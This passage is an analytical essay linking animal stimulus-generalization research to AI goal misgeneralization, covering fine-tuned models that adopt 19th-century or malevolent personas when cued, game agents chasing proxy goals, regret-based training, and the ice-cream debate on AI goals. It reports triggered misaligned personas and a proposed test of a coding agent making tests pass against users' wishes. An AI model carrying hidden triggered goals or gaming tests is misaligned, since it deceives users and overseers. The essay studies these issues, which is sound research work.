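A cue determines when a behavior appears, but the behavior itself can be much broader than the training examples. In 2025 Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that answered a request for a bird species with an outdated 19th-century name. The model then acted as if it were the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds. When asked, it said the US had 38 states, and it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Betley and colleagues call this "weird generalization". In a similar experiment, a model that had learned to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

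It is hard to see this as a response that weakens with distance, because the number of states is far from bird names in subject and no training example mentioned it. The examples shared a period that none of them stated, and that period carried over.

Betley and colleagues explain the result as approximate Bayesian inference. A modern assistant would almost never answer only with archaic bird names, so the training data are far more probable if the assistant has a 19th-century persona. A persona that is Victorian only about birds would fit the data equally well, so something else must favor the broad persona. Betley and colleagues suggest that the narrow persona is more complex for the network. Turner and colleagues had found that narrow misalignment needs larger parameters than broad misalignment to reach the same training performance. The original training text also contains many 19th-century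 speakers, and presumably none who are 19th-century only when discussing birds.

This is Shepard's reasoning about consequential regions, with a persona in place of an interval of wavelengths. Yet the size principle, which favors the smallest region that contains the examples, should have picked the birds-only version. It may not apply here because it assumes the examples are random draws from the region, whereas this kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to predict the answers and not which questions people will ask. If so, 208 questions about birds are not evidence against a broad persona. Betley and colleagues don't discuss the size principle. They describe their own explanation as after the fact, and it doesn't predict what effect a new dataset will have.

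Contrasting examples can confine a persona to its training context, just as they can confine a language. In the original Hitler experiment, ordinary examples made up 97% of the data and the persona appeared only with the distinctive formatting. Clarke and colleagues trained two small models on 600 archaic bird names, all given in reply to a user with a particular first name. At most 10% of the models' answers to that user then showed a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised that share to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma, while the persona stayed rare for everyone else.

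### Switches that look like gradients

Averaging can produce a smooth generalization gradient even when behavior switches between two distinct patterns. In *Effects of Averaging Data During Stimulus Generalization*, Migler (1964) trained two rats to press two keys in succession for food. During slow clicks (2.5 per second), they had to wait at least six seconds between the presses. During fast clicks (45.8 per second), they could press the second key immediately. When Migler tested six click rates in between, the median waits were also intermediate, as in an ordinary gradient. But the rats rarely waited an intermediate time. They either waited a long time or pressed immediately, and the click rate changed only the proportion of each. Migler suspected that averaging might also contribute to the usual gradients for a single key.

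The same doubt applies to most of the figures for language models. A misalignment rate of 8.7% means that about one answer in twelve was misaligned, not that every answer was slightly misaligned. Harm also declines with distance in activations, but that result comes from average scores, so it could reflect a changing mixture of plainly harmful and ordinary answers. A smooth curve is therefore compatible with a discrete persona if resemblance to the training context determines how likely the persona is to appear. That combination fits the evidence on cues better than a gradient or a category alone. Misaligned answers became more frequent as prompts came to resemble the training context, even when the wording meant the opposite, and the answers contained things that no example had taught.

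A case in which both the cue and the behavior were new is the hardest to explain by similarity to the training examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the machine that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in the second *Terminator* film; in the first film, he plays a malevolent one. When they told the model that the current year was the one in which the first film is set, it adopted malevolent goals, although neither the year nor such goals had appeared in the fine-tuning data. Summing similarities to benevolent examples should not produce the opposite behavior. A defender of summed similarity could include the model's original training text, some of which describes the first film, but a sum over that much text could fit almost any result.

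Learning can look all-or-nothing. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer in the manner of various US presidents, each triggered by a code with the president's number hidden in it. They then tested it on codes for presidents left out of training. The training runs differed only in their random seeds, yet in some the model never learned the pattern. In others, accuracy on the new codes rose from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in how well the model fitted its training examples.

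## Whether gradients over stimuli say anything about goals

A generalization gradient describes how a single response, such as a pigeon's pecking, varies with the stimulus. A goal organizes many different actions around one outcome, so an agent that finds its usual path blocked will look for another. An agent with the wrong goal may run, jump and dodge to pursue that goal in a place it has never seen. Whether the animal findings apply to goal misgeneralization depends on whether goals generalize the way single responses do.

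### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known case is an agent that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level and kept running to that end when the coin was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels, in which a character starts at the left and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

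They also trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. Making 2% of the levels this kind greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They then worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could hit only by accident. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed the coin less often than that, so the coin had some control over its behavior, though position had far more.

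It is harder to say what goal the agent had instead. It had a policy that chose its actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running right, away from the spot its critic rated highest. The policy had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall". The simpler description of the run past the wall is that the agent kept doing what had worked everywhere else, although the run also resembles a response that keeps growing beyond S+.

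### Cues that always occur together

Similarity can't explain why the agent followed position instead of the coin. Two numbers can describe the place the agent heads for, with the first set to 1 if it holds a coin and the second set to 1 if it is the end of the level. In training the place is always (1, 1), and in the test the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each option differs from the training case in one number, so any measure that treats the two cues alike puts them at the same distance from it. The training rewards don't favor either cue, because both were present every time.

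When two cues always appear together in training, their relative influence depends on the learner. The Rescorla–Wagner rule divides the available strength between them in proportion to how fast the learner learns about each. If the learning rate is 0.4 for position and 0.1 for the coin, position ends up with 0.8 of the strength and the coin with 0.2. The agent would then run to the end and still show a slight pull toward the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor substitutes that use simpler features or that bring reward more often than the intended goal. This is reasonable, but it doesn't let us calculate the learning rates in advance.

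When two features of a stimulus predict food equally well, pigeons don't all respond to the same one. Vila and Monroy (2015), in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*, describe a 1961 experiment in which Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck a key. Pecking earned food when the key showed a white triangle on a red background, but not when it showed a white circle on green. After six sessions, Reynolds presented each shape and color separately, without food. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at plain red. He gave no reason for the difference.

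Later experiments complicate the result by showing that a feature that seems to have no control in one test can show some in another. Farthing and Hearst (1970) found pigeons more sensitive to color than to shape. Wilkie and Mason (1976) measured how quickly birds learned about each part afterward and concluded that both parts had gained some control. Kendall and Mills (1979) found that laying the unrewarded shape over the rewarded color reduced pecking, so the birds had learned about shape even though color drew more pecks.

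Vila and Monroy tried a similar design on people, who had to find a hidden exit marked by both a colored symbol and a corner of a triangle. All four students in the first experiment relied more on the symbol. In a second experiment, which varied the symbol's color, the corner gained more control. Which cue people rely on more seems to depend partly on how noticeable the other cue is.

Neural networks show the same kind of variation, and here researchers can rule out differences in upbringing. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently following color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test in a smaller maze with 100 agents that differed only in the random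 seed, which determines a network's starting values and the levels it practices on. Most strongly preferred the gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

They attribute this to the way computers store images, with separate channels for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel alone, in which case a green line barely stands out and the agent goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can see the green line and tends to choose it. To check this, they trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference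 for color or shape was therefore a choice of channel, which the researchers call arbitrary. Someone who tested only red lines would have concluded that these agents prefer color.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. These agents had the same design and training procedure, whereas Reynolds's two birds may have differed in eyesight or experience. When cues always occur together in training, a theory based only on the training data can at best give each possible goal a probability.

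### How rare the telling cases can be

A trainer can deliberately settle which cue controls behavior by including situations in which the cues don't occur together, just as contrasting trials let one feature of a display control a pigeon's behavior. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such situations training needs. They define a proxy goal as a reward function that favors similar behavior to the true goal in most training situations but radically different behavior in some new ones. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly by the true goal. For example, if the cheese is always in the corner of a maze, a mouse that seeks cheese behaves the same as one that seeks the corner, but the two go to different places when the cheese is elsewhere.

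Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner then averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score, so training that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best may stop with that mouse. The paper's first theorem proves the general version of this result, that training can settle on the proxy goal, but doesn't give the probability that it will.

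The alternative trains against regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. An adversary picks the levels with the greatest regret, and the agent learns to minimize that worst case. The corner-seeking mouse loses almost nothing on average, but its regret can be close to 1 in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary keeps sending it to those mazes. By the second theorem, an agent within a small margin of the best result on this measure is also within that margin of the best score in deployment, provided the adversary could have picked the deployment levels.

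Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The table gives the share at which standard training began to produce the intended goal.

| Game | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | About 1% |
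| Keys and chests | Opening chests with keys | Collecting keys | About 10% |

Training against regret required fewer distinguishing levels. In the first game, every such method generalized correctly when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with less. The simpler method stores and replays levels with high regret, and the more advanced one also edits them to make similar levels. Both usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above that in the original mixture. The advanced method generalized correctly at every share above zero when it was given the exact best score for each level.

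That last condition matters because a trainer usually doesn't know the best possible score. When the advanced method estimated it from the agent's own best result, it did worse than standard training in keys and chests. An agent seldom scores well by luck on a level with few chests, so the estimate for those levels was too low and the adversary missed the levels that mattered. Replay also can't find a distinguishing level that never occurs, but editing levels to create such cases solved the problem even when the original mixture had none. All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the rare cases.

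The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a similar picture. Levels that end without a coin would transfer control from the end to the coin, as the unrewarded green key did for the white line. The result is the same however rare those levels are, but if they are ten times rarer, the change takes about ten times as long. The adversary speeds it up by presenting them more often. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't draw this comparison.)

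### The ice cream dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use ice cream in a well-known argument about AI goals in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) retells it, aliens who had studied human evolution closely could work out that people would crave fat, sugar and salt. They would not predict ice cream, since bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits the description just as well. Yudkowsky concludes that knowing how an AI was trained doesn't let anyone predict what it will want.

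Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "You don't get what you train for," and explained this in terms of new options. A taste for sweet and fatty food led people to eat well until they invented Oreos and Doritos.

Ice cream combines more sugar and fat than the foods that shaped human taste, so liking it best is a preference outside the range of those foods. This looks more like the steady rise in responding along an intensity dimension, or the response to a supernormal stimulus, than like Hanson's small displaced peak. Peak shift also requires an S−, and nobody has identified one for ice cream. The direction of the preference was predictable, since aliens who guessed "more fat, more sugar, some salt" would have been roughly right and missed only the specific product. In an informal survey of people who had tried bear fat with honey and salt, three preferred ice cream, two preferred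 the bear fat and one had no preference. The sample was tiny and limited to people willing to eat bear fat, but it suggests the aliens' guess was reasonable.

Other examples fit peak shift less well. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025), not the Hanson who trained the pigeons, lists sucralose and sex with contraception among the book's cases. Sucralose tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, and contraception separates sex from having children. In both cases, people kept pursuing one of two things that used to go together, as the agent did when the coin moved. A gradient helps explain why people like very sweet food, but not why they pursue sweetness rather than energy.

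Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with evolution is a mistake. He argues that evolution gave people reward circuits but did not directly shape what any individual wants. When a person eats ice cream, the circuits respond and the person becomes more likely to seek it again, so in his view ice cream is one of that person's training examples. Comparing our ancestors with modern people therefore involves two learners who trained in different worlds, whereas goal misgeneralization concerns one learner that meets something new. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, which he admits is not easy when the reward function is itself learned.

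Pope accepts that behavior can arise without direct reward, for example from misleading correlations in the training data, and says only that ice cream is not such a case. So his view is compatible with Hanson's result, in which pigeons responded most strongly to a stimulus that had never earned them a reward.

Both sides may be right about different steps. The pleasure of a first mouthful of ice cream comes from a taste system that evolution shaped on other foods, and it may be stronger than the pleasure those foods gave. This resembles a response that peaks outside its training range. Seeking out more ice cream is then ordinary learning from reward, as Pope says.

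Language models trained against a reward model go through the same two steps. If the reward model gives its highest scores to answers more extreme than any that people judged, the language model will actually receive those scores for writing such answers, and it will learn to write them much as a person learns to buy ice cream. Following Pope's advice then requires a reward model that is accurate beyond the data it was trained on. Critics of Pope make the related point that when systems keep learning after release, developers choose the mechanism that gives out rewards, as evolution did, but not each reward.

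The dispute also depends on how developers build the system. A comment on *inner alignment in salt starved rats* describes two possibilities. In one, a training run shapes the whole system, as evolution shaped the whole brain. In the other, developers write a general learning algorithm that can pursue goals with foresight and invent new concepts, as the commenter thinks part of the brain already does. Yudkowsky's argument assumes something like the first, while Pope compares a training run to a single lifetime.

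### Where a goal differs from a peck

Hanson chose every light that his pigeons saw, but an agent in a game chooses what it will see next with each move, so small preferences can add up. An agent that steps right 60% of the time and left 40% will be to the right of its starting point after 100 steps in about 97% of runs. An observer who saw only its final position would mistake this mild preference for a firm goal. Researchers can still apply the gradient view if they measure each choice instead of the final position. The effect on training is harder to account for, because an agent that always runs right rarely comes across a coin on the left and so gets little training that would weaken the habit.

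A more serious objection is that agents stay skilled when their goals misgeneralize. Summed similarity predicts that responding weakens away from the training examples, but the coin agent didn't get noticeably worse at dodging enemies as it ran to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on simulated paths through a grid. Their method estimated a probability above 99.9% that a path straight to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, compared with only 7% for a path that wandered until it met a memorized route.

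A defender of the gradient view can reply that a skill and the cue that directs it may generalize separately. Practice on 100,000 levels made the skill broad, while the coin's position never varied. Competent behavior also doesn't prove that a system plans. A planner heading for the spot where coins had always been should have stopped at the passable wall or turned back, and the agent did neither. It had no memory and chose each action from the current image. The reply is weaker for systems that do plan. If an AI compares possible outcomes and works backward from the one it prefers, the useful gradient is over outcomes, and we would learn little from measuring its individual actions.

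Pretraining may make the animal comparison too pessimistic. Pope points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them care about it, whereas an AI trained on human writing will have concepts of human values. Training could then at least select the right goal. But laboratory animals also bring earlier learning to a task, and it can lead them to rely on the wrong cue. In an experiment that Williams describes in *Attention in the Pigeon*, rats that already knew a tone signaled a shock learned little about a light that accompanied the tone for eight trials. This effect, called blocking, takes time to appear. After only one trial with the tone and light together, the rats feared the light as much as rats that had never heard the tone alone.

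Earlier learning can also direct attention to a whole kind of feature. In two experiments that Williams reviews, pigeons that had solved a problem by color solved a new color problem faster than pigeons that had previously relied on patterns. Two other laboratories ran similar experiments and found no difference. Pretraining probably makes some goals much easier to learn than others, but when several familiar concepts fit a model's training data, researchers would still have to find out which one it favors.

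Finally, a gradient doesn't show whether the learner still wants the outcome. To test this, psychologists train an animal to press a lever for a food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill. They then return the animal to the lever without giving any food. An animal that presses to get the food presses less right away, while one that has only formed a habit keeps pressing. The two could have had identical gradients before the food lost its appeal.

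The salt-starved rats are an example of behavior that changes with need. They had learned to avoid a lever that signaled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. When experimenters made them short of salt for the first time, the rats approached the lever at once, before tasting the water in their new state. Their experience with the lever had been entirely bad, so the gradient from training would have predicted avoidance. This also limits Pope's account, since the rats sought something that had never rewarded them.

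The same approach could work for AI systems, though I know of no one who has combined it with a generalization gradient. Researchers could train a coding agent to make tests pass and measure how often it does so on increasingly unfamiliar projects. They could then repeat the measurement after telling the agent that the tests are faulty and the user no longer wants them to pass. If the whole curve drops, the agent was responding to what the user wanted. If the curve stays where it was, the agent learned to make tests pass whether or not the user wants that.

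### Goals that come in amounts

The coin agent had to choose between a coin and a wall, which don't lie on a common scale. Some learned goals are amounts, such as how many keys to collect or how long an answer should be, and the gradient view makes firmer predictions about these.

Keys and chests is the closest case so far. In the original version by Langosco and colleagues, each chest needs a key, and only opened chests earn reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every additional key led to another reward. When the levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

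Suppose a level has 3 chests. A fourth key is worth nothing, but training never included a worthless key, so the learned value of keys was still rising at the edge of the data. If the agent learned a direction, it should collect too many keys, as the networks' outputs in the earlier extrapolation experiments kept rising where their training curve did. An agent that learned a simple rule like "pick up every key" would do the same, so this experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

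If the goal is an amount, and training penalized amounts smaller than those it rewarded, the system should prefer more than the rewarded amounts. The excess should shrink if training also penalizes amounts that are too large, since in animals an S− on each side of S+ removes the shift. Training an agent on several levels with surplus keys would test this. The prediction fails if the agent still collects useless keys after it has often lost time doing so.

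The mistake may also stay hidden until the system has more options. An agent that always prefers sweeter food will eat food that scores 10 for sweetness if that is the sweetest it can find. If it learns to make food that scores 30, it will eat that instead, though its goal hasn't changed. Soares describes this pattern in his remark about Oreos, which implies that tests limited to the range of options in training can miss an error that would appear in a more capable system.

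Researchers can also measure a generalization gradient directly for goals about places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to 122 different positions in one maze layout. The agent succeeded at more of the positions when trained with more distinguishing levels or stronger methods. Plotting its success against the cheese's distance from the corner would give this gradient and show whether the agent's pursuit of the cheese fades gradually or stops abruptly away from the place where it learned to find it.

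Even a complete set of such measurements would not determine which quantity a model comes to favor. If longer answers always had more headings during training, the model could favor either length or headings, and two copies trained with different random seeds might differ in which one they favor.
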